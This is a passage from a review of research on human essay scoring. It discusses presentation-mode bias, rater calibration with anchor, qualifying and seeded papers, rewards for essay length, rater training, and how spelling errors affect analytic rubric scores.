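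*Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz, Hoffmann and Kania, 2020), a much larger German study, found the opposite. Trained raters scored 430 essays by ninth- and tenth-graders, both in the original handwriting and as typed copies, and gave the typed copies about 0.1 scale points more for both content and style. The difference was statistically clear but small, and its size varied with the text's quality, grammatical errors and genre. The raters judged content and style, so visible spelling errors may have mattered less than in Massachusetts.

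Warning the German raters that people tend to underrate typed essays might have led them to raise the typed scores further and widen the gap. A program should measure which way its own raters are biased before it trains them to correct the bias.

Some recent studies find no overall difference between scores for handwritten and typed essays. In Pearson's *Digital Assessment Research* (2024), ten experienced markers scored 72 English exam scripts in both forms, at least a week apart. The form had no significant effect on scores, although handwritten answers to the longest question sometimes scored slightly higher. Markers said that typed answers seem shorter, and Pearson plans to train markers to focus on content instead of apparent length. Pearson sells exams in both forms, so it has an interest in finding them equivalent. Ten markers are also too few to rule out a small bias.

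An overall average can also hide opposing biases. Karimi's Georgia State University dissertation, *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, compared handwritten and typed versions of 75 essays from an English proficiency exam. Preliminary results showed no significant overall difference. But seven of the ten human raters had a statistically significant bias related to format, and 27 essays got significantly different scores in the two formats. All ten raters preferred reading typed essays, yet some gave handwritten ones higher scores.

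In the score equation, B is close to zero here, but the individual departures, b, are large, so writers' scores would still depend on which raters they got. A general warning about print would help some of these raters and mislead others, so each would need feedback on their own scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that Karimi included as another rater, was generally consistent, but its scores on particular criteria also varied with whether the essay was handwritten or typed.

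Lestari notes that most studies of whether markers favor handwritten or typed essays are at least 20 years old. Markers' expectations of typed work may have changed since then.

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has proposed that exam boards offer on-screen and paper exams as separate qualifications with different questions, according to nasen, a British charity for special educational needs. Markers would then no longer score handwritten and typed answers to the same exam, but universities and employers would still have to decide whether grades from the two qualifications are equivalent.

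## Anchor papers, qualifying tests and seeded papers in statewide tests

Russell and Tao trained four raters against one bias, but a statewide test can need more than a thousand raters. To make them all apply the same standard, it relies on a more general routine of anchor papers, qualifying tests and seeded papers, which testers call calibration. Raters learn from the experts' examples what earns a high score, so calibration affects how they treat length and handwriting even though it isn't aimed at either in particular.

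### Calibration in an 11-state test

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes how calibration worked in an English test that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in spring 2017. The study covers short responses, which raters scored 0, 1 or 2, but not the full essays. In the writing tasks, students wrote or revised part of a short text, such as its introduction or conclusion. In the research tasks, they analyzed, evaluated and used information about a topic.

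Would-be raters needed a four-year degree, references and a successful interview. Their training had four steps:

1. They studied the rubric. Each research task had its own, while writing tasks of the same type and grade range shared one.
2. They read anchor papers for each score.
3. They scored at least one practice set and got feedback.
4. They took a qualifying test of two ten-response sets. To pass, they had to match the expert scores on 70 percent of at least one set. Giving a 0 to a response that the experts had scored 2, or the reverse, meant failing that set automatically.

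During live scoring, 5 percent of the responses were seeded papers. A second rater independently scored 15 percent of responses. Supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to reread and gave those raters feedback. Seeded papers compare raters with experts, whereas double scoring only compares them with one another. Measurement Inc., which employs Palermo, considers seeded papers the best way to check accuracy.

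The qualifying test is less strict than it sounds because each set has only ten responses. Leaving aside the rule about two-point errors, a rater who would match the experts on only 60 percent of responses in the long run would still have a 62 percent chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 on at least one of the two sets. Earlier studies that Palermo cites found that such tests are generally unreliable, largely because they are short.

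Most raters pass their qualifying tests. In *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face* (Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, 2010), 120 experienced raters took three qualifying sets, and 98 percent of them reached 70 percent on at least one. Many probably deserved to pass, but a test that almost everyone passes does little screening. ETS advises programs to justify the thresholds they use, because no single threshold suits every test.

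### What the seeded papers showed

The 1,329 raters in the 2017 test gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 seeded papers. On average, a score was 0.15 points away from the expert score, so a typical rater was a point off on about one response in seven. Palermo estimated how much of the variation in these errors was associated with each part of the scoring process.

| Source | Share of variation in errors |
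|---|---|
| Scoring team | 0.7% |
| Task | 2.9% |
| Rater | 2.9% |
| Response | 22.1% |
| Unexplained | 71.4% |

Palermo thinks the shares for teams, tasks and raters were small probably because training and monitoring worked. That's plausible, but the study had no untrained raters for comparison. The raters' share, 2.9 percent, also makes them seem more alike than they were. In Palermo's model, the average error was 0.16 points, and the standard deviation among raters was about 0.06. A rater one standard deviation better than average would be a point off on about 10 percent of responses, and a rater one standard deviation worse on about 22 percent. The share looks small because nearly every error is either zero or one point, so much of the variation is due to chance, whoever does the scoring.

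As a group, the raters got neither better nor worse over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day.

The responses themselves mattered much more. Palermo tested eight text features and found that responses were harder to score accurately if they had varied sentences, sophisticated vocabulary, many words about the order of events, or many related words in neighboring sentences. They were easier to score if they had vague wording, wrongly capitalized names, confusions between words that sound alike, or a high proportion of different words. Together with the type of task and the students' grade, these features explained 13 percent of the variation between responses. Writing tasks were harder to score than research tasks, perhaps because their shared rubrics gave raters less specific guidance.

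Errors in a response made it easier to score, most likely because responses full of errors are often plainly weak in other ways too. But raters and experts may also have agreed on these responses because both marked them down for the errors, even where the rubric didn't ask for it. Seeded papers can't distinguish between these explanations, because a score counts as accurate whenever it matches the experts'.

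Palermo's eight features did not include word count, though the proportion of different words may partly reflect it, since common words repeat more often in a longer text. *Features of difficult-to-score essays* (Wolfe, Song and Jiao, 2016) tested length directly on full essays. Length and variety of vocabulary together explained 25 percent of the variance in how easily raters matched the expert scores, and shorter essays were easier to score accurately. A long essay gives a rater more to weigh. Raters may also differ in how much they reward length, and those differences would add up over more words. But larger errors on long essays don't show whether raters score them too high or too low.

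Qualifying test results only weakly predicted accuracy in live scoring. Two raters 20 percentage points apart on the test would be expected to differ by less than 0.02 points in average error. Raters who had made a two-point error on one qualifying set and passed the other had average errors 0.02 points larger than comparable colleagues, or about one extra one-point mistake in every 50 responses. People who failed the test never scored live responses, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

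Scoring experience, higher degrees and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference to raters' accuracy. Raters working at home were about as accurate as those in scoring centers, and evening shifts were slightly less accurate than day shifts. Palermo argues that states should reconsider rules requiring experienced raters, teachers or scoring centers, because they raise costs without clearly improving the accuracy of scores. A scoring company would benefit from that change, but earlier studies had also found that raters' backgrounds mattered little.

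### How committees choose the papers

A panel of experts, often called a range-finding committee, usually chooses the anchor, practice and qualifying papers. In the study by Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, at least three committee members independently scored each of 600 randomly selected essays, then reviewed them together to agree on a score. Scoring directors picked 400 of these for the raters in the study. They kept difficult essays but dropped blank, off-topic and very unusual ones, which raters in a live program would pass to a supervisor.

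Dropping unusual papers makes sense, but it could affect what raters learn about length. Excellent 150-word essays and 500-word essays with no substance are both unusual, and they would best show raters the difference between length and quality.

Oregon's *Facilitator's Guide to Leading the Scoring Session* includes the reasoning behind a set of training papers. It is for teachers learning to score high school writing from 1 to 6 on several qualities, where a 4 meets the standard. Scoring directors from around the state met for three days twice a year to agree on the official scores. One paper, by a student still learning English, has frequent grammatical errors. It gets a 3 for conventions but a high 4 for ideas, and the commentary tells raters to look past the errors to see the ideas, which makes it a good training paper for countering the halo effect.

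The commentary treats length differently. An essay of about 196 words on the Pendleton Round-Up, a rodeo, gets a low 4 for voice and for word choice, with a note that its shortness could justify a 3. The commentary also says it is difficult to give a 4 for any quality to an essay with only 13 sentences. This is reasonable for word choice, because Oregon's scoring guide lists text too short to show variety as a weakness in that trait, and 13 sentences leave little room for variety. The argument is weaker for voice, which a writer can establish in a paragraph.

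The eight papers as a set also favor length. The commentary describes all three papers that don't meet the standard for ideas as short, and the two with the highest scores as long and complex. It doesn't describe any of the passing papers as short. A teacher could easily conclude that good essays are long. The guide tells trainers "Do not get dragged off track" by anyone who wants to argue about whether a score is valid. That keeps a session on schedule but makes it harder for a teacher to point out a bias in the official scores.

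### The same rubric with different anchors

Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003), in *Operationalizing the Rubric*, describe anchor papers as the rubric's operational definition, in that they determine what its words mean in practice. To test this, they collected ratings of writing by 317 third-graders, 180 fifth-graders and 172 eighth-graders. Twelve raters used anchors from several grades, while separate groups of six or seven used anchors from a single grade. All the raters used the same rubric.

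*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) compares anchors from one grade with anchors from three grades. The two sets of anchors produced different scores and ranked the students differently. The difference in scores makes sense because a paper that stands out among third-graders' work looks ordinary next to an eighth-grader's. That difference could change how many students pass, but it wouldn't necessarily favor one third-grader over another.

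The change in ranking is more serious, because some students moved ahead of others even though the essays and the rubric stayed the same. The anchors may have changed which qualities raters looked for. If the best anchors come from older students, they will probably be longer, and raters may give more weight to length. Popp and colleagues attribute the differences to the anchors, not to one group of raters being more severe overall. But different people scored under the two conditions, and any two groups of raters will rank some essays differently, so the anchors may not explain all of the reordering.

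In *Anchor paper selection procedures and their impact on direct writing assessment*, Matthews (2000) checked whether Tennessee's writing test program had followed its technical manual from 1993 to 1998. Matthews had been the manual's main author. The anchor papers didn't represent the whole student population, and the regions that supplied the most anchors also had higher average scores.

One explanation is that raters preferred essays resembling the anchors. If many of the high-scoring anchors came from one region, raters would take its students' habits of phrasing and organization as signs of quality. But regions with stronger writers might also supply more of the high-scoring anchors, and their averages would be higher whichever anchors the program used. To tell these explanations apart, a second group of raters would have to score the same essays using anchors from other regions.

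### Two anchor sets compared

Suppose a program scores essays from 1 to 4 and chooses two anchors for each score. The table gives the word count of each anchor in two possible sets.

| Score | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 100 | 200 and 400 |
| 2 | 200 and 200 | 200 and 400 |
| 3 | 300 and 300 | 200 and 400 |
| 4 | 400 and 400 | 200 and 400 |

With set A, a rater can score every anchor correctly by giving one point per hundred words. If the program builds its qualifying sets the same way, this rater will get 10 out of 10 without reading the essays. A careful rater will also get 10 out of 10, so the program can't tell them apart. If the rubric calls a 4 "thorough", even a conscientious rater who has seen only 400-word examples of a 4 could reasonably take that to mean long. The SAT samples Perelman looked at were much like set A.

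With set B, the same rule gives every short anchor a 2 and every long one a 4, which matches the experts' scores on only two of the eight papers. It also gives a 4 to a long paper that the experts scored 1, the kind of error that would make a rater fail a qualifying set in the 2017 test. Raters have to work out what the short 4 and the long 4 have in common. One might develop a single example precisely while the other develops three. They also see that the long 1 repeats itself or copies from the reading passage.

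Longer essays usually score higher on real tests, and some of that difference may be deserved, so raters who train only on set B may learn to ignore length even when the extra words develop the argument. The committee also may not find papers for every cell, since some tasks can't be done well in 200 words. A sensible compromise would keep some of the usual link between length and score and add several papers that break it, with commentary explaining their scores. Palermo similarly recommends including enough hard-to-score responses among the anchor, qualifying and seeded papers.

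### Teaching a standard or warning about errors

Calibration is a form of frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a common standard from scored examples and practice applying it. The older alternative, rater error training, warns raters about mistakes such as leniency or the halo effect. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, reviews the research on both, which is mostly about ratings of managers or college instructors.

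Early error training taught raters what a normal pattern of scores should look like. In a 1978 experiment by Bernardin, students who had more of this training gave their instructors fewer uniformly high scores and fewer near-identical scores across different qualities. But a good instructor may deserve high scores for everything. Two years later, Bernardin and Pence compared 72 students' ratings with those of an independent group whose ratings they assumed to be accurate. Students with error training avoided uniformly high or near-identical scores but were less accurate than students with no training.

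In 1984 Pulakos assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate videos of managers. Raczynski reports that frame-of-reference training alone gave the most accurate ratings and error training alone the least accurate. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers cite the same experiment as evidence that combining the two works best, so it is unclear whether adding error training to frame-of-reference training helps.

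Researchers agree much more that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. A 1994 meta-analysis of 29 studies by Woehr and Huffcutt found a large effect. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, covered more than four times as many studies and also found it effective. However, *Rater training*, in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, argues that past studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for training to look successful. In its own experiment, repeated practice at rating improved accuracy.

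There is less research on essays. In a 1998 study by Weigle, 16 raters scored essays before and after training with expert-scored papers. They became more consistent, but some were still more severe than others. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 raters in Georgia to train either alone at their own pace or in groups with discussion, then had them score the same 50 essays. The two methods were about equally effective, so raters seem able to learn the experts' standard without costly group sessions.

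Most of these studies define accuracy as agreement with experts or another reference group. If the reference scores reward a surface feature, training that leads more raters to reward it will appear to improve accuracy, and a warning that reduces this bias will appear to fail. This problem doesn't justify the early error training, which discouraged patterns of scores that could be correct. Russell and Tao's training was more specific because it showed raters one bias in their own scores.

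### If the experts reward length

The score equation can be extended to show the main weakness of calibration. Suppose the experts' score for a paper is q + Xs, where X is their own reward for a surface feature, and their discussions have removed any chance error. The difference that a seeded paper measures is then

rater's score − experts' score = (B + b − X)s + c + e

Training and monitoring move raters toward giving a surface feature the same weight as the experts do. If the experts give it no weight, raters move toward giving it none, as intended. But if the experts give 0.4 points for every extra hundred words, a rater can match their scores at every essay length only by doing the same.

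Balancing the lengths of the anchors, as in set B, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the experts gave a 4 to both a 200-word essay and a 400-word essay. If s is again the number of words above 200, in hundreds, and X is 0.4, the short essay has a quality of 4 and the long one only 3.2. Raters who study the two as examples of the same standard will learn to overvalue long essays.

The qualifying test would then favor raters who share the experts' bias. Suppose a ten-paper set has five 200-word papers and five 400-word papers. A rater who judges quality perfectly and gives no credit for length would match the experts on all five short papers. On the long ones, the experts' scores would be 0.8 points higher before rounding. If quality is spread evenly between whole points, the rounded scores would differ on 80 percent of the long papers. The rater could therefore expect only 6 matches out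 of 10, and would have about a 46 percent chance of reaching 7 on at least one of two sets. An equally good judge of quality who rewards length as the experts do would pass every time.

If the first rater does pass the qualifying test, the seeded papers will keep showing that their scores for long essays are lower than the official ones, and a supervisor will step in. The supervisor may change the rater's scoring just by pointing out how much more material the long paper contains, without mentioning length or even thinking about it.

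Accuracy figures like Palermo's measure only how far raters' scores are from the experts' scores, so they can't show whether the experts behind the 2017 test rewarded length.

To detect the bias, a program has to use a test that doesn't rely on expert scores. For handwriting, it could seed the same response twice, once handwritten and once typed, and compare the average scores. For length, it could adapt the experiment that Kobrin and colleagues proposed for the SAT and seed the same essay with and without padding. The range-finding committee could take the same test before it scores the anchors.

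## Whether trained raters rely on length less than untrained ones

If calibration passes on the experts' preference for long essays, trained raters could reward length more than people who have only read the rubric, the opposite of what testers would hope. Fleckenstein and colleagues studied both kinds of rater, using the holistic 0-to-5 rubric of the TOEFL, ETS's English test for non-native speakers.

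### Length in the trained raters' scores

The German and Swiss students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than knowing the subject. The instructions listed ideas, organization and language as the qualities that counted. They didn't mention length, but they told students to use as much of the time as possible. The essays averaged 311 words, and the mean score was 3.35.

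Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38 percent of the variance, and adding length (word count) explained another 24 percent. Length and the background variables without proficiency explained 40 percent, so adding proficiency explained another 22 percent, about as much as length had added.

Based on the published coefficients, essays scored about 0.52 points higher for each extra hundred words before the researchers accounted for proficiency, and 0.36 points higher afterwards. Proficiency therefore explains roughly a third of the link between length and score.

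The proficiency measure was a weak basis for deciding how much of the rest was bias. Of its four components, students' confidence in their own English writing was most closely tied to the combined measure, followed by their English grade and then the listening and reading tests. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that later studies add tests of grammar and vocabulary, or of writing in the student's first language. Including the English grade could also understate the bias. If teachers had rewarded long essays in class, the grade would contain some of the same bias, and controlling for it would hide part of the raters' reward for length.

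### The trainee teachers

The first study had no untrained raters, so it can't show the effect of training. The 84 trainee teachers in the second study were students at a German university, with an average age of 23 and no experience of rating such essays. They received the TOEFL rubric and some background on the students who wrote the essays, but no scored examples.

Each trainee rated nine essays, one for every combination of three expert scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths. Short essays had up to 261 words and long ones at least 319. The researchers used only essays that had received the same score from both ETS raters. The trainees' average scores were as follows.

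| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

Overall, the trainees scored short essays 0.41 points higher than long ones. Most of that gap came from the weak essays, where it was 0.84 points. It was 0.19 points at each of the other two levels. Among essays with an expert score of 3, the differences could be due to chance.

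As noted earlier, this could be a bias against long essays or a sign that the experts over-reward them. The score equation shows how large either bias would have to be. Let X again be the experts' undeserved reward for length and T the trainees' equivalent. An essay with an expert score of E has a true quality of E − Xs, and the trainees' average score for it is

trainees' average = E + (T − X)s + c

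where c is the trainees' general leniency. The experiment estimates only the difference T − X. If the long essays had about 140 more words than the short ones, the gap of 0.41 points works out at roughly −0.3 points per hundred words. Trainees who penalize length by 0.3 would produce that result if the experts were unbiased. So would unbiased trainees if the experts over-reward length by 0.3. Both groups could even over-reward length, the trainees by 0.2 and the experts by 0.5.

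In all three explanations, the trained raters rewarded length more than the trainees did. Chance errors in the expert scores probably don't explain this difference. Long essays usually get higher expert scores, so the few long essays that got a 2 probably include some scored too low by chance, and the few short essays that got a 4 probably include some scored too high. New raters should therefore have scored the long essays higher than the short ones, but the trainees scored them lower.

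A more serious weakness is the small number of essays. Each cell of the table is based on only five essays, and the statistical analysis treated the trainees, not the essays, as the sample. A couple of odd essays among the short, weak ones could have produced much of the 0.84-point gap. The nine essays were also an unnatural mix, since only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were long with a score of 2, and only 22 were short with a score of 4.

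### Why the researchers blame the trainees

Fleckenstein and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They regard expert scores as the best available measure of writing quality, so they think longer essays deserve at least part of the extra credit experts give for length, and they conclude that teachers would benefit from learning to give it too.

Two explanations have been suggested for why the trainees might undervalue length. Many teachers of English as a foreign language see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more of them. German students also tend to get about 90 minutes for an argumentative essay in an exam, so the trainees may not have appreciated how hard it is to write 350 words in 30 minutes. The professional raters had learned to value length from extensive training on five-paragraph essays. That would explain why the two groups differ, but it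 doesn't show that the professionals were right to reward length.

The explanation about mistakes doesn't fit well with *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (Barkaoui, 2010), in which 31 experienced and 29 novice raters scored essays by learners of English and explained their scores. The experienced raters gave more weight to linguistic accuracy and referred more often to criteria that weren't in the rating scale. The novices gave more weight to argumentation and were more lenient. If that pattern held in Germany, we would expect the professionals to be the ones who marked long essays down for their errors.

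Untrained teachers don't always mark long texts down. Fleckenstein and colleagues found only two earlier studies of how text length relates to teachers' overall judgments, both published in German, and longer texts got higher grades in both.

### A higher correlation but the same reward

A simpler comparison has both groups score the same ordinary essays, which are not selected by expert score. Attali (2016) did this in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, recruiting 48 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In about half an hour, they scored 20 training essays from a college-level test, seeing the correct score after each one. Eighteen came close enough to the correct scores to continue, and 14 of them scored 100 more essays. Sixteen raters with at least nine months' experience of the test had already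 scored the same essays.

The newcomers' scores were less closely related to essay length than the experienced raters' scores, even though an unskilled or unmotivated rater could easily fall back on length. The difference was statistically significant. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite this result and a similar one from another 2010 article by Barkaoui, *Explaining ESL Essay Holistic Scores*, which also found a slightly stronger correlation between length and score for experienced raters. They conclude that training and experience might reinforce a tendency to overvalue length.

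But a correlation doesn't measure how many points raters give for length, because it also falls when scores vary more for other reasons, such as inconsistency. The number of points is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, a patent document on Attali's training method, contains both figures. The last row of this table is their product.

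| Average across raters | Newly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with word count | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Extra points for an essay one standard deviation longer | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The two groups gave the same number of extra points for longer essays. Using medians instead of averages gives 0.53 for both, though multiplying averages is only an approximation. The newcomers' scores correlated less with length only because they varied more for other reasons. The newcomers used more of the scale, so length accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their scores. Both groups scored the same essays, so any real difference in quality between the long and short ones was the same for both, and T − X was therefore close to zero. Barkaoui's result might shrink in the same way if the novices' scores were more spread out.

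In the German experiment, people who had only read a rubric rewarded length less than the experts did. Attali's newcomers, who had received feedback on 20 expert-scored essays, rewarded it about as much as the experts did. Calibration may have taught them to reward length as the experts did, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different tests and very different people. Attali also kept only the newcomers who agreed well with the experts, and they may have already shared the experts' view of length before they started.

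### Padding and mathematics answers

Evidence about padding is more favorable to trained raters. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, studied "shell language" in the GRE, ETS's test for graduate admissions. Shell language consists of stock phrases that frame an argument and lengthen the essay without adding to its content. They tested a program that detects these phrases on more than 200,000 essays, then used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores.

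GRE raters may be good at discounting stock phrases, but they might not discount repetition or a weak second example in the same way. The comparison also has the reference-score problem, since people who rescore an essay could give the same undeserved credit as the original raters. Here the new scores were lower than the originals, which Bejar and colleagues interpret as leniency in the original scoring.

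Expertise in a subject doesn't remove the link between length and score. Condor (2024), in *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features*, analyzed 7,065 short answers to 31 mathematics questions. Several subject experts had scored the answers with rubrics that covered only the mathematics. After accounting for grammar and for key phrases common in the best answers, an answer with 20 more words was still expected to score about 0.2 points higher on scales that ran to 3 or 4.

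The size of this effect varied widely between questions. If it followed a normal distribution, longer answers would have scored lower on about one question in five. Raters who simply liked long answers would probably have rewarded them more evenly across questions, so some of the extra words may have contained mathematics that deserved credit. Condor does not claim that length caused the higher scores.

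### Training with essays of varied length

According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, Bejar proposed a way to reduce the reward for length in *A Validity-Based Approach to Quality Control and Assurance of Automated Scoring* (2011): train raters on responses that vary in length at each score level, as in the balanced anchor set described earlier. ETS's best practices now similarly recommend examples with different lengths, vocabulary and grammatical structures at every score point.

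The reasoning is sound, but published tests of the idea are hard to find, and ETS gives the advice without experimental evidence. The closest is the comparison of experienced and new raters, but it doesn't help because nobody reports how varied the experienced raters' training essays were.

The German essays suggest that a program could find suitable examples, though not many. A pool of 600 similar essays would include about seven long ones with a score of 2 and ten short ones with a score of 4. Their scores also most need checking, since an unusual combination of length and score is more likely than a typical one to come from a rating error.

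### An experiment that would settle it

These studies provide no good evidence that ordinary training makes raters rely less on length. They also don't establish that training makes raters rely on length more, because none of them randomly assigned people to training and then measured their response to length separately from quality.

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed the research on length and suggested designs for further studies. According to the review, as quoted by Fleckenstein and colleagues, correlational studies can help rule out length as a cause of higher scores, while experiments can establish that length is a cause. Having raters score the padded essays that Kobrin and colleagues proposed for the SAT would show how much a group of raters rewards length. To find out how training affects this, researchers would also need to control which raters are trained.

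Researchers could randomly assign new raters to three groups. One would get only the rubric, one ordinary calibration, and one calibration with essays of varied length at each score. All three groups would score test essays before and after training. Each test essay would have three versions: a 250-word original, a 350-word version padded by repeating the same points, and a 350-word version that adds a new, relevant argument. No rater would see two versions of the same essay.

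Suppose the new argument is worth 0.5 points and padding does not affect an essay's quality. The table shows how four kinds of rater would score the longer versions relative to the original.

| Rater | Padded version | Developed version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no credit for length | 0 | +0.5 |
| Adds 0.3 points per hundred words | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Subtracts 0.3 points per hundred words | −0.3 | +0.2 |
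| Responds only to length | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Without the developed version, the second and fourth raters would look identical. The difference in scores between the two longer versions shows whether raters still notice better content. This matters because training could reduce the extra marks raters give for padding just by making them suspicious of every long essay.

Padding probably makes an essay a little worse, so even an unbiased rater might score the padded version slightly below the original. This makes it hard to say exactly what score difference would show zero bias, but the groups can still be compared because they would all score the same versions. The researchers would need dozens of essays, so that the result didn't depend on a few of them, and a second test some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. If the group with ordinary calibration gave more credit for padding than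 the group with only the rubric, calibration would be teaching raters to reward length. Bejar's proposal would pass if the third group gave less credit for padding than the second and just as much for the new argument.

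## Analytic and holistic rubrics in experiments on spelling

An analytic rubric is meant to keep a rater's reaction to a surface feature from affecting more than one scale, whereas calibration is meant to change the reaction itself. A rater who dislikes misspellings can record that on the spelling scale and then judge the argument separately. In the score equation, each scale has its own B, which for spelling errors should be zero on every scale except spelling.

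Spelling is a good way to test whether analytic rubrics keep surface errors from affecting other scores, because researchers can add misspellings to an essay without changing its argument. If the score for the argument still falls, the rubric hasn't prevented a halo effect.

### One error or seven per hundred words

Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, ran this test with 51 trainee English teachers from universities in Kiel and Basel. The trainees rated four argumentative essays by secondary school students who had been learning English for five years. Experts considered two of the essays strong and two weak. All four were between 450 and 465 words long, so length couldn't explain differences in scores.

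The researchers made two versions of each essay, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per hundred words (about 5 in the whole essay) and one with seven (about 32). The errors included missing full stops and misspellings such as "articel" and "developpments". Each trainee rated a strong and a weak essay with few errors, and a strong and a weak one with many. They first gave each essay a holistic score on a six-level scale, then scored it on seven analytic scales with four levels each.

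| Scale | Few errors | Many errors | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 1.10 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.86 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.32 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.29 |
| Holistic score | 3.99 | 3.32 | 0.87 |

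The effect size expresses each difference relative to how much the scores vary. The spelling errors lowered the spelling score most, as they should, but they also lowered five of the six analytic scores that they shouldn't have affected. Only the difference for the introduction and conclusion could be due to chance.

Some of these five are clearer cases of bias than others. A missing full stop runs two sentences together, which a rater could reasonably count as bad grammar, and a misspelled word can look like one the student doesn't really know. The scale for support of arguments, however, covers only whether the examples are varied and the writer explains their relevance. Spelling has no bearing on that, so the loss of 0.20 points is hard to defend, although it is one of the smallest effects.

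The same figures give a rough idea of how much the analytic scales helped. If a program ignored the spelling score and added up the other six, the extra errors would lower an essay's total by 2.0 points, about 35 percent of the 5.7-point gap between the strong and weak essays. On the holistic scale, they lower the score by 0.67 points, or 45 percent of the gap. Scoring spelling separately and then discarding that score would therefore remove only about a quarter of the penalty. The analytic scores might have done better if the trainees hadn't given the holistic score first, since it could have influenced the others. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the order.

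### A one-sentence warning

For their second study, Jansen and colleagues recruited 66 trainees to score the same essays. Before scoring, 30 randomly chosen trainees read a sentence saying that studies had found that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read a general request to judge the texts in a balanced and fair way.

Across the two groups, spelling errors lowered all six scores that should have been independent of spelling. The warning reduced this effect on three of them: support of arguments, vocabulary and overall task completion. In the table, points lost are the average score for essays with few errors minus the average for essays with many. Two column headings in the published averages appear to be swapped, because each group's overall averages match only if the headings are exchanged. The points lost assume that correction. The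 effect sizes come from a separate analysis that the swap doesn't affect.

| Scale | Points lost after general request | Points lost after warning | Effect size of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support of arguments | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Overall task completion | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
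| Organization of paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

In total, the warning cut the penalty on these scales from 3.65 points to 2.09 (43 percent). That is a large effect for one sentence, given that Russell and Tao's training on typed essays included scoring practice and discussion. The warned trainees gave misspelled essays about the same low marks for spelling as the others did, so they still noticed the errors.

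This result is less certain than it appears, though, because the tests for the three scales were one-sided and could detect only a reduction. With the more common two-sided test, only the result for support of arguments would have been statistically significant.

Spelling also affected the trainees who got the general request much more than those in the first study, who deducted only 2.0 points in total for it on the same essays. The warned group's 2.09 is no better than the first study's result without a warning. The trainees in the second study were about five years younger on average, so they may have been more sensitive to spelling, and the warning may have brought them down to the level of the first group. Alternatively, the group that got the general request may have been unusually harsh by chance, in which case a repeat would probably find a smaller benefit from the warning.

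It isn't clear why the warning worked on some scales and not others. Jansen and colleagues suggest that trainees have a clearer idea of what good support or vocabulary looks like, while an introduction and conclusion are harder to judge. But they had explained the first study's result by saying the introduction and conclusion were easier to judge separately. Chance seems a simpler explanation for at least some of these differences.

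The warned trainees gave higher scores for support to essays with many errors (2.65 instead of 2.39) and lower scores to essays with few (2.72 instead of 3.00). We would expect this if good spelling had earned the cleaner essays undeserved credit. But as with Russell and Tao's raters, deliberate compensation could produce the same pattern, and nobody retested the trainees. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Heitzmann and others in which prompts alone made trainee teachers' diagnoses of students worse, perhaps because the trainees had too much to think about.

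### Ten points for mechanics

Another way to limit the influence of spelling on scores is to give it a small, explicit weight in the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tried a rubric that gave mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, only 10 points out of 100. They wrote two answers to a question about economic globalization. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited sources, but contained 20 errors in spelling, grammar and sentence structure. More than 300 university students, many of them working teachers, each scored one of the answers, first without the rubric and then with it.

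With the rubric, the polished answer averaged 68 points and the correct one 59. Mechanics accounted for only 2.5 points of that gap. The polished answer also scored higher on both content criteria, with 17.9 to 15.4 for understanding the argument and 18.2 to 16.1 for understanding globalization. It cited no sources but still got 8.7 out of 15 points for citing them, while the answer that did cite sources got 9.3.

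Some raters explained their low scores by saying that the student hadn't cared enough to check the spelling. Russell and Tao's raters had reacted similarly to errors in typed essays. A rater who thinks this way is judging the student's effort, which the rubric had no scale for.

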